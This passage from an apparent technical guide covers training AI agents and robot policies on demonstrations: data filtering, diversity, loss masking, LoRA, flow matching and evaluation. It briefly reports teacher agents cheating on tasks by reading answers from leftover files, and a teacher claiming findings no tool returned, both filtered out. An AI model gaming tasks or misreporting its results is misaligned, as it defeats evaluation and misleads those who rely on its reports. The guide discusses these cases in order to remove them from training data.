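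The team kept a run only if conventional software accepted the result. A planner had to read the PDDL and find a plan, and a separate validator had to confirm that the plan reached the goal. Starting from about 200 runs, the team produced about 5,000 by rewording the problem descriptions and renaming the objects, which does not change whether a plan is valid. A language model then graded the reasoning in each run, because a run can end in a valid plan after several pointless repairs. About 2,000 runs passed, containing between 12,000 and 15,000 individual decisions. Because these all derive from about 200 original runs, the set is less varied than its size suggests.

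The trained model outperformed its teacher, GPT-5-mini. It solved 94.9% of the planning problems in PlanBench, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini, and 88.8% of a set of scheduling and travel problems, compared with 51.5%. Mangannavar and colleagues credit the filter, which let the model copy the teacher's successes rather than its average behaviour. They call the filter essential but report no training run without it. Fixed rules also handled about a third of the model's decisions, and some of the gain may come from those rules.

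The validator checks only that the plan solves the problem as written in PDDL. If the translation left out one of the user's constraints, a valid plan can still violate it. The planner also sometimes runs out of time on hard problems, and the team discards those runs, although some may have been correct.

Most tasks have no such validator, but developers can often run a program and check the result. *SWE-Next* (2026) started with 102,582 candidate coding tasks and kept the 2,308 that worked when executed, about 2%. Developers can also repair a faulty task instead of discarding it. Zhang and colleagues sent each rejected scientific task back to the model that wrote it, with an explanation of the fault, and recovered 49.4% of the tasks rejected in the first round. Three researchers with doctorates then examined 600 of the finished tasks, and all three approved 95.5% of them.

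### How much filtering helps

Filtering improves the average trajectory but leaves fewer of them. Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off directly. Strong models had solved their command-line tasks in 417 runs. The team removed runs of fewer than 20 steps as too easy, along with runs that cheated, for example by reading the answer from files that an earlier version of the software had left behind. That left 291. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on the 80 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0:

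| Earlier training | All 417 successes | The filtered 291 |
|---|---|---|
| None on agent tasks | 33.8% | 32.4% |
| 48,000 coding trajectories | 36.4% | 38.9% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity once a model has basic agent skills. That may be right, but on 80 tasks the differences amount to about one task in the first row and two in the second. The experiment shows that removing 30% of the data did little harm. A stronger reason to remove cheating runs is that a learner may copy the cheating, and a benchmark score might not reveal it.

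*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no earlier work that scored agent trajectories on several aspects of quality and measured the trade-off between each aspect and dataset size.

### Success and difficulty

Keeping only successes also shifts the data toward easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues had a model sort their scientific tasks into four levels of difficulty, and ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 tasks from each. From the easiest level to the hardest, it solved 94, 86, 57 and 41. If developers kept those 278 successes, the hardest level would make up 15% of the data instead of 25%, and the easiest would make up 34%. *SWE-Master* reports the same tendency in coding, where most of the solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns and the success rate fell as runs grew longer. Developers can restore the balance by giving the teacher more attempts at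 hard tasks. At a success rate of 41%, collecting 100 demonstrations takes about 244 attempts.

Whether the balance needs restoring is less clear. Zhang and colleagues built five training sets of 30,000 trajectories each, with average difficulty ranging from 2.4 to 3.2 on their four-point scale. Agents trained on harder sets were not consistently better or worse.

Lu and colleagues measured difficulty by the learner's performance and found that it had a large effect. They gave a vision-language model eight attempts at each training example. An example was easy if all eight were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of each kind, using photographs of everyday objects. They tested the copies on similar photographs and on ImageNet-R, which shows objects in drawings, sculptures and other art.

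| Training examples | Change on similar photographs | Change on artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Medium | +7.3 points | +1.4 points |
| Hard | +7.1 points | −14.1 points |

In the full training set, 13.5% of the examples were hard. Removing them raised the average score across four unfamiliar test sets from 57.6% to 62.1%, but lowered the score on familiar photographs from 93.7% to 91.4%. Hard examples also produced larger changes to the weights, which may explain how so few of them lowered the scores on unfamiliar test sets this much.

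This seems to conflict with the previous section's advice to use demonstrations where the learner almost never succeeds, but an agent's demonstration shows every step towards the answer, which an image label does not. In the earlier example, the learner makes ten decisions in a row and gets each one right half the time. It will fail all eight attempts more than 99% of the time, so the eight-attempt test would remove the task as too hard. Yet the demonstration is easy to learn from, because the learner already gives every correct decision a probability of 0.5. For agents, it therefore makes more sense to measure difficulty step by step and to look closely at steps that the learner gives almost no probability.

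### Facts the learner does not know

A learner may give a step a very low probability because the step depends on a fact it never learned. Suppose the training data include a question about where an obscure painter was born, answered with the name of a town. The learner can lower its loss by memorising the town, but also by becoming more likely to name some plausible town whenever it gets this kind of question, a habit that carries over to other painters.

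Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on questions that a model had to answer from memory. They first sampled the model's answers to find which facts it could already recall, then varied the share of new facts in the training data. The model learned new facts more slowly than those it could already recall, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it could recall before. Stopping training early prevented much of this increase in errors. The most useful examples were facts that the model got right only some of the time, which fits Lu and colleagues' result for medium examples.

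An agent can usually look up a fact, so demonstrations can teach it to search instead of teaching the fact or leaving it out. If the teacher searches the code for the name of an obscure function before using it, the name is in the learner's input and the learner practices searching. A teacher that types the name from memory gives the learner practice in inventing function names. Developers can check for facts supplied from memory by listing the names, numbers and addresses in each of the teacher's actions, and flagging any that do not appear earlier in the trajectory and that the learner does not produce by itself. OffSeeker's fifth filter catches a related fault by removing runs in which the teacher claimed to have found something that no tool had returned.

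The same approach works for facts that no search will find. In a few demonstrations, the teacher can search, find nothing, and report that the information is missing, which gives the learner an alternative to making something up.

### Kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues built four kinds of task from each scientific program: reproduce the whole analysis, carry out one part of it, fill in a missing function, or find and correct an error. Leaving out any one kind lowered the average score on four tests by 4.7 to 6.2 points, more than half of the 8.5 points that training on all four had added. They write that they controlled for the amount of data, but they compare against the model trained on the full collection, so part of each drop may come from having fewer trajectories. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), a mixture of four kinds of coding trajectory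 gave better results than one kind alone, but the full mixture was also larger than the single-kind sets of 280 and 213, so the amount of data may also explain part of that gain.

*Environments* are the places where the agent works, such as software projects, websites or kitchens. The experimental evidence is best for environments, and the next part describes it.

Users word the same problem in different ways. Rewording requests takes little effort, as the planning orchestrator's expansion from 200 runs to 5,000 shows, but it adds no new decisions. Lin and colleagues write some problem descriptions with explicit guidance and others with very little, and can include or leave out a hint. This variation is closer to real use, where one person pastes in the full error message and another writes only that the program has stopped working.

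*Recovery from mistakes.* A competent teacher's runs contain few recoveries, so developers can start the teacher in a situation that has already gone wrong. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, the agent that prepared the environment had overwritten part of a system library, and the teacher had to find out why some basic commands no longer worked. Zhang and colleagues insert errors into working scientific code. This kind of damage is easy to produce in quantity, but because the learner didn't cause it, it may not resemble the problems the learner does cause, which developers can find only by running the learner.

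When a recorded run contains both a mistake and its correction, developers can keep the whole run as input and train only on the correction. Lauffer and colleagues did this in the yamllint example, where they kept the weaker model's turns as input but did not train on them. Discarding every run that contains an error would lose these corrections.

### Number against diversity at a fixed budget

A team that can record 1,600 demonstrations could record 400 in each of four places or 50 in each of 32. The standard evidence on this choice comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on a real robot. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, the researchers recorded demonstrations in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on varying numbers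 of places and demonstrations per place, then tested them in eight new places with new objects.

Collecting demonstrations in more places kept improving the results, but collecting more in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon, using 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each. The robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places, respectively.

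The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score followed a power law in the number of places, so each further improvement takes more additional places than the last. With 32 places, the robot scored 0.933 out of 1 on placing the mouse. The researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, which is 37 times as many for a gap about one-seventh the size.

Later studies have mostly agreed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews an experiment by Black and colleagues that varied the number of locations the robot data came from, between 3 and 104, while keeping the amount of data fixed. The robot generally did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of locations increased. With 104 locations, it did almost as well as a robot trained in the test homes.

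Shi and colleagues trained models on three different tenths of a collection of a million robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned each model on the same four tasks. The model trained on a tenth of the settings, such as particular kitchens or tables, scored 0.33 on average. The one trained on the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test scored 0.36. The one trained on a tenth of the demonstrations from every task scored 0.46, even though a smaller share of its demonstrations involved the skills in the test (59% compared with 71%). So at this scale, variety helped more than relevance. Adding demonstrations while keeping the variety also helped, since the score rose to 0.58 with the full million.

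In two experiments, language-model agents generally scored higher when their demonstrations came from more software projects. Lin and colleagues kept the number of trajectories at 100 and found that the score rose each time they drew them from more projects. Zhang and colleagues held the number of trajectories, the average difficulty and the mix of task types constant, and varied the share of their code projects that supplied the data from 20% to 100%. Scores on all four tests tended to rise with that share. At 20%, the trained model did about as well as the untrained one on two of the tests, or slightly worse, so a narrow set of demonstrations can cancel the benefit of training.

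A third result, from *SWE-Bench++* (2025), is weak evidence. A model trained on a varied mixture solved 11 of 300 coding problems and one trained on a concentrated mixture solved 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that controlled studies of scaling in robot learning are still rare and calls for experiments that vary quantity and diversity independently.

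Not every kind of variety helps. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, where the robot needed only one good speed, variation between people made results worse. *EgoVerse* (2026) kept the total at two hours of video, varied the number of people recorded from one to 16, and evaluated the model on recordings of a 17th. The model had to handle an unfamiliar person, so variety among people was part of the task. *EgoVerse* found that variety in people and variety in scenes complement each other, and that their relative importance depends on the task.

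The evidence on mixing data from different robots is also divided. *HubEgo-100K* cites a project that pooled data from 22 robots and raised the success rate on new skills from 27% to 76%. Shi and colleagues found that, given enough demonstrations from a new robot, a model pretrained on a single robot adapted to it at least as well as one pretrained on many. With only 125 demonstrations per task, pretraining on many robots was slightly better. Their single-robot data came from one organisation with strict recording standards, so the consistency of the data may explain the result better than the number of robots.

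A reasonable rule is to vary whatever will vary in use, and to keep everything else the same.

### Small curated sets

The best-known argument for small datasets comes from research on chatbots. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without RL. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In a separate test with a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but sixteen times as much data from the same source did not. The team concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

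Small sets of demonstrations can also improve agents substantially. Training on Lin and colleagues' 291 trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 1.0 from 10.3% to 32.4%. Training on the 48,000 trajectories from ordinary coding tasks raised it only to 22.1%, so a few hundred examples of the right kind of work helped more than a very large number of a related kind. Training on both raised it to 38.9%. With the coding data held fixed, improvement levelled off once around 200 of the 291 trajectories were included.

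For broader skills, larger sets continue to help. Zhang and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3% on scientific tests before training, 46.4% after training on 2,000 trajectories, and 51.5% after training on the full set. The source of a small set also matters. Training on about 2,100 trajectories from each of two earlier collections, one purely biomedical and one drawn from far fewer code projects, lowered the average to 43.3% and 41.9% respectively. *LIMA*'s conclusion therefore holds best when the model already has the skill and needs to learn when and how to use it. Several hundred demonstrations are a sensible first batch, because training on them shows whether the score is still rising.

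### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants 2,000 demonstrations, after filtering, to train an agent that repairs software. The evidence favours using many projects, so the team collects 20 demonstrations from each of 100 projects. No experiment has established the best number per project for language-model agents. The robotics figure of 50 is for precise physical movement, and Zhang and colleagues' collection averages about nine.

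Each project's 20 demonstrations consist of 14 ordinary repairs, four that start from a damaged state, and two in which necessary information is missing. The estimate of how many attempts the teacher needs is based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rates on Zhang and colleagues' four levels, and on an assumed 50% for the last two rows. The estimate also assumes that later filters keep 70% of successes, as Lin and colleagues' filters did. The final column is the number of demonstrations multiplied by their length. The lengths for the four levels are Zhang and colleagues' averages, and those for the last two rows are assumed to be 12 and 5 steps.

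| Situation | Per project | Demonstrations | Teacher succeeds | Attempts needed | Decisions to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, level 1 (easiest) | 3 | 300 | 94% | 456 | 1,860 |
| Repair, level 2 | 4 | 400 | 86% | 664 | 3,240 |
| Repair, level 3 | 4 | 400 | 57% | 1,003 | 6,040 |
| Repair, level 4 (hardest) | 3 | 300 | 41% | 1,045 | 4,920 |
| Recovery from a damaged state | 4 | 400 | 50% | 1,143 | 4,800 |
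| Necessary information missing | 2 | 200 | 50% | 571 | 1,000 |
| Total | 20 | 2,000 | | 4,882 | 21,860 |

The team has to pay for almost 4,900 attempts to get 2,000 demonstrations. The hardest repairs take more than twice as many attempts per demonstration as the easiest.

The last column shows an imbalance that isn't visible from the number of demonstrations. Cases with missing information make up 10% of the demonstrations but less than 5% of the decisions, because they are short. The most important decision in these cases, to stop and report what is missing, occurs only once per demonstration, so it accounts for 200 of almost 22,000 decisions, or about 1%. If the agent must do this reliably, the team can collect more of these cases or repeat them during training. Recovery has the same problem. In a 12-step demonstration, perhaps three steps diagnose the damage and the rest are ordinary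 work, so only about 1,200 decisions teach recovery itself.

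## Training the agent on the demonstrations

Training software turns each trajectory into one long sequence of tokens, marks the tokens the teacher wrote, and adjusts the network to make those tokens more likely. Robot policies are trained in much the same way, but their outputs are usually continuous movements, which often need a different loss.

### From a trajectory to training targets

A *chat template* turns the messages in a trajectory into a single sequence by labelling each message with a role and putting special marker tokens around it. Lambert lists the traditional roles as system (standing instructions), user (what the person writes) and assistant (the model's replies). In an agent's trajectory, the teacher's turns have the assistant role, and command output has either the user role or a separate tool role.

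The software also builds a *loss mask*, which has a 1 for every token that counts towards the loss and a 0 for every other token. If A is the set of tokens the teacher wrote, the loss for one trajectory is

L = −(1/|A|) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens i in A

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard objective for agents. The model still reads the masked tokens as context but is not trained to predict them.

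Take the point in the yamllint run where the teacher has just created a script and now runs it. With invented probabilities, the tokens might look like this:

| Token | Written by | Mask | Learner's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `File` | Environment | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| `created` | Environment | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `python` | Teacher | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| `repro` | Teacher | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
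| `.py` | Teacher | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| End-of-turn marker | Teacher | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `Error` | Environment | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The losses for the teacher's four tokens add up to 1.55, an average of 0.39. Without the mask, the total would be 7.17, and more than three-quarters of it would come from the environment's text, mostly from an error message that the learner could not have predicted. The end-of-turn marker must also count toward the loss, because otherwise the learner isn't trained to stop and may generate the error message itself.

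The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so one pass through the network gives the losses for every turn. The earlier tokens always come from the recorded demonstration, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*.

Lambert describes an alternative that "unrolls" a conversation into one example per reply and trains only on the final reply in each. This produces many more tokens to process. If each of 30 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the single sequence has 30,000 tokens, while the 30 unrolled examples total 465,000. Unrolling is still the right choice when the agent's software rewrites the history between turns, for instance by deleting old reasoning, because no single sequence matches the agent's input at every turn.

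### Which tokens should count

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking the prompt: predicting it wastes training signal, and the model may memorise prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, warns that if the environment's text isn't masked, a search agent learns to predict the search engine's output as if it were the agent's own choice. The guide recommends building the mask segment by segment along with the trajectory, then checking that it has the same length as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and has at least one 1. With an all-zero mask, a run can finish without teaching the model anything. These checks can't detect a mask that covers the wrong turns, so it also helps to print and read the tokens that count toward the loss in a few trajectories.

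Zhang, Makhija and colleagues tested whether masking the environment's output helps. They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. The masked version learned to predict only the teacher's tokens, while the unmasked version also learned to predict the terminal output. After SFT, the masked 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a single attempt, and the unmasked one solved 4.4%. With 8 billion parameters, the masked model solved 9.2% and the unmasked one 7.9%. The same RL training then raised the smaller masked model to 5.6% and the smaller unmasked one to 7.2%. For the larger pair, the masked model was still better on a single attempt (12.3% against 11.0%), but the unmasked one solved more tasks when given 16 attempts at each (27.0% against 23.6%).

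The researchers found that training on actions alone made the model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before SFT. Training on the output as well preserved the model's knowledge of what commands do, and the model tried more varied commands during RL. The evidence comes from one kind of environment, and the reported error margins cover variation between attempts but not between training runs. Masking the output is still the better default for an agent that goes into use straight after SFT, but if the agent will go on to RL, unmasking the output is easy to try because it requires no other change to training.

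Long trajectories can also outweigh short ones. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) sums the loss over each trajectory's tokens before averaging across trajectories, so a demonstration with ten times as many counted tokens has ten times the weight. The formula above divides by the number of counted tokens, which gives every demonstration equal weight. In the previous section's budget, dividing this way would give the short demonstrations with missing information their full 10% share of the loss.

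Reasoning can outweigh commands in the same way. In a turn with 190 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token command, the command makes up 5% of the tokens, although it is the only part that affects the environment. If a trained agent reasons fluently but gets the details of its commands wrong, weighting the command tokens more heavily may help.

### Training settings

The *learning rate* controls how far each update moves the weights. According to Lambert, SFT typically uses a rate 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining, because SFT has less data and starts from a strong model. The open model OLMo 2 used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Olmo 3 used between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, partly because its software packs several examples into each sequence. Each update then averages over more tokens, so it is less noisy and can take a larger step.

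Lambert's example script prints a model's answers to the same prompts every 50 updates, which helps show whether the learning rate is too low or too high. If it is too low, the answers keep rambling, repeating the prompt and including malformed role markers. If it is too high, the model overfits, and its answers have the right format but poor content. The best rate depends on the model and data, so it is worth trying several, as Xie and colleagues did in the sweeps described in a later section.

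Zhang, Makhija and colleagues made a single pass through their data, which took 781 updates of 64 trajectories each. The 2,000 demonstrations in the previous section's budget would give only 31 updates per pass, so a small set usually needs several passes. With too many passes, the agent memorises the demonstrations. The loss on the training demonstrations keeps falling while the loss on held-out ones rises, and the agent may start using file names from the demonstrations in projects that don't contain them. Ren and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar tasks dipped and later recovered, so stopping at the first bad result can also be a mistake.

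Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs a lot of memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the *rank*, the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. But SFT seems to need more trainable numbers than RL, as it did in Morris and colleagues' experiment on school maths. If the training loss levels off early and a higher rank lowers it, the first rank was too small.

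Training on new demonstrations can damage older skills. The smaller Qwen3 model solved 3.0% of a set of code-editing tasks before SFT on terminal trajectories and 1.4% afterwards, although the larger model improved from 2.4% to 3.9%. The usual remedy is to mix in examples of the older skills. Robot developers also train on mixed data, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) credits this for the robot model π0.5's ability to work in unfamiliar places. The loss on the new demonstrations doesn't measure performance on older skills, so developers have to test those skills before and after training.

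The training format also has to match the format used when the agent runs. Chat templates use different markers, and a model trained with one template may write malformed tool calls or fail to stop when run with another. Tool names, standing instructions and the rules for shortening the history should match too. A simple test is to pass a demonstration through the software that will run the agent and compare the resulting tokens with the training sequence.

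For robots, the equivalent is action scaling. *ScaleVLA* (2026) rescales movements using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, then reverses the scaling before sending commands. If a range of ±4 cm became ±1 in training, an output of 0.5 means 2 cm. Using the statistics of another robot whose range was ±8 cm would turn the same output into a 4 cm movement.

### Two ways around an obstacle

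Suppose a robot arm has to get past an obstacle that extends 6 cm to either side of its path. From the same camera image, half the demonstrations go 10 cm to the left (−10) and half go 10 cm to the right (+10). If the policy outputs a single number x and training minimises squared error, the average loss is

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

This loss is lowest at x = 0, so the policy steers into the obstacle, which no teacher did. Choosing either safe side would double the loss to 200. If 60% of the demonstrations went left, the best output would be −2, and the policy would still hit the obstacle.

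One of the two versions of the robot model *A1* (2026) uses absolute error. In the obstacle example, absolute error would make the policy follow the majority. If 60% of demonstrations go left, the best output is −10. With an even split, every value from −10 to +10 has the same loss, so the policy could still hit the obstacle.

Dividing the movement into bins avoids the problem. The policy gives each bin a probability, and log loss is lowest when the bins at −10 and +10 each get 0.5. Putting all the probability on the middle bin would make the loss infinite. When the robot acts, it samples a bin and goes left or right. However, bins limit precision, and output is slow because a sequence of movements takes many tokens. FAST, a tokenizer from the company Physical Intelligence, compresses action sequences so the model generates fewer tokens.

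*Flow matching* produces a distribution over continuous movements without bins. In *ScaleVLA*'s version, training picks a demonstrated action A, some random noise ε and a time τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The network receives x, τ and the robot's observations, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimizing squared error. When the robot acts, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in a few steps. Although the loss is still squared error, the noise is now an input, so different noise can lead the robot around different sides of the obstacle.

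In the obstacle example, with 10 cm scaled to 1, the ideal prediction is (m − x)/(1 − τ). Here m is the average of the two demonstrations, −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x, which works out as tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) for standard normal noise. Four equal steps give:

| Starting noise | After step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.24 | +0.35 | +1.00 |
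| −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −1.00 |
| +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.50 |

The first step moves towards the middle because the starting noise is equally compatible with both demonstrations. As τ grows, a positive x becomes much more likely to have come from the demonstration on the right, so the action moves that way. The last row ends at 5 cm and hits the obstacle because four steps are too coarse for a start so close to the middle. With ten steps, the number *RoboQuest* (2026) used with π0.5, the same start ends at +1.00. More steps take longer, so *ScaleVLA* runs its large vision-language network once and repeats only the smaller module that produces actions. *Diffusion policies* also turn noise into an action over several steps, by learning to remove the noise.

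*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy for cars could express both left and right turns but was inconsistent in complicated city traffic. To improve how the network processes images, the paper added a second output that was trained by ordinary regression and used only during training.

### Whether real demonstrations have this problem

Many researchers have attributed the success of flow and diffusion policies to their ability to represent several valid actions. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* by comparing flow with plain regression on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow did better mainly on those that needed high precision.

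In one of these tasks, Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Pan and colleagues put the robot where both sides were equally good, sampled many actions from the flow policy, and found that they all went to the same side. They then replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, averaging should have made it fail, but success only fell from 0.97 to 0.95. On Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Flow also beat regression on Tool-Hang, 0.72 to 0.64, when the demonstrations came from a teacher that always took the same action in the same state.

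Their explanation is that camera images and joint positions contain so much detail that two demonstrations almost never start from the same observation. A regression policy can therefore learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. They attribute flow's remaining advantage to the combination of refining an action over several steps and adding noise during training. A two-step policy that combines these features but does not learn a distribution scored 82.2% on a set of long simulated tasks, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression.

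*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) also reports that trained policies often learn only one option per observation. This matters when a later stage needs varied actions, for example to sample many and pick the best. Squared error fails when the same state has two good actions, but most benchmarks contain few such states. Before switching to a more complicated policy, developers can look for demonstrations with very similar observations and very different actions.

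Large mixed collections are more likely to contain such conflicts. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train a robot model on good and bad demonstrations, including failures, and warn that naive training would average the different strategies in them. They add labels to the model's input giving the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When using the trained model, they can set these labels to request fast, high-quality behaviour. Shi and colleagues adjusted the demonstrations to deal with operators' different speeds, whereas Ai, Amin and colleagues keep the differences and label them. In the obstacle example, a label for "left" or "right" would leave only one correct answer in each case, so even squared error would work.

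### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements. *π0* (2024) used chunks of 50 actions, while *CogACT2* (2026) uses 30 and *ScaleVLA* uses 16 on one of its benchmarks. To build training examples, developers pair each recorded observation with the chunk of actions that follows it. A 200-step demonstration with chunks of 16 therefore gives 185 complete, overlapping examples.

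Predicting movements in chunks helps the robot stick to a choice. Suppose its first five movements are too small to change what the camera sees, and the policy chooses left or right separately each time with equal probability. The chance that it chooses the same side all five times is only 1 in 16. Now suppose the policy predicts all five movements together, and the demonstrations are the sequences (−2, −4, −6, −8, −10) and (+2, +4, +6, +8, +10). A flow policy generates a whole sequence from one sample of noise, so it keeps to one side. Policies with discrete tokens get the same benefit because each token depends on the ones before it. A policy trained with squared error still averages the two sequences, which gives five zeros.

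The robot cannot react to new images while it carries out a chunk. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of 16 actions lasts 0.8 seconds, long enough for an object to slip. Developers therefore often execute only the first part of each chunk and then predict a new one. *ScaleVLA* can also compute the next chunk while the robot is still moving. If chunks are too long, the robot reacts late, and if they are too short, it hesitates or changes direction jerkily. Pan and colleagues found that chunk length and network design affected success more consistently than the choice between flow and regression.

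Current models often combine the two kinds of loss. In π0.7, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict compressed action tokens through log loss, while a module with 860 million parameters learns to produce continuous action chunks through flow matching. The flow-matching loss does not update the larger model, which therefore trains only on the more stable log loss. *RoboQuest* fine-tuned π0.5 to write its next subtask in words and then produce the movements, using a loss equal to the log loss for the words plus ten times the flow-matching loss.

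### Reweighting the tokens

For language models, most recent proposals keep the demonstrations and change how much each token counts. Log loss raises a token's logit by 1 minus its probability, so the increase is largest for tokens to which the learner assigns low probability. In the yamllint table, the increase is 0.05 for `.py` and 0.6 for `repro`, and it would be 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that an unlikely token may be valuable new information, a mistake, or an arbitrary choice of words, and log loss treats all three the same.

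*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the learner's current probability for that token. This cancels the division by the learner's probability that distinguishes SFT from a policy gradient. The push becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for `repro` and about 0.01 for the token with a probability of 0.01. On five maths tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after DFT. SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

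DFT fails when the learner needs to acquire something new. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, explain the pattern by how well the model already predicts the demonstrations. They compared log loss with a loss of −p, which gives the same updates as DFT:

| Training data and model | Average token probability before SFT | Score before SFT | Log loss | −p |
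|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letters drawn with keyboard characters, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, training with −p made the model worse, although its score was zero both before and after. The similarity of its answers to the correct ones fell from 45 out of 100 to 10, while training with log loss raised it to 82. Li, Qiu and colleagues explain that −p puts most weight on tokens the model already considers likely, which reinforces its errors when those tokens are unreliable. On maths, ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked slightly better than −p, reaching 38.2%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from dropping unlikely tokens.

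DFT also reduces variety. Suppose 60% of demonstrations use one command and 40% another. Training with log loss settles at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under DFT, updates on average keep favouring the more common command until its probability approaches 1. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token. The reduced variety may explain some of DFT's gains on maths, since *On the Generalization of SFT* tested its models at a temperature of 1, where a model with more spread-out probabilities makes more random mistakes. Testing the ordinary SFT model at a lower temperature would be a useful comparison.

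Other proposals try to keep the benefit while avoiding the failures. *PriFT* (2026) describes one that gives unlikely tokens a smaller weight but keeps it from vanishing, and another that adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A third gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident and more to those where it is uncertain. *Focal loss*, an older method, gives unlikely tokens more weight, which is the opposite of DFT. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) concentrates on tokens between those the model has mastered and those it rates as very unlikely.

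The experiments with DFT and −p used tasks with a single answer, so they don't show how reweighting affects an agent over many turns. An agent's demonstrations often contain both familiar reasoning and unfamiliar tool calls, and a model trained with DFT would learn the tool calls slowly. Ordinary log loss is therefore the safer starting point. Before training, developers can measure the model's average probability separately for reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens, and try reweighting only on tokens of a type whose average is already high.

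## Testing the trained agent

After training, developers usually check the loss on demonstrations they kept out of training, called the *validation loss*. A low validation loss shows that the network has done more than memorize its training examples. But these demonstrations contain only states that the teacher reached, so developers also have to run the agent in its environment and count how often it succeeds.

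### Validation loss and success in use

An average over many decisions can hide errors in the few that matter. If a trip involves 1,000 small steering decisions and one turn at a junction, a network that gets only the turn wrong will have a low average error but won't reach its destination. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car and compared their steering errors on recorded driving with their success at reaching a destination. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation was only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointing left and right, which resemble what a car sees after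 it has drifted off course.

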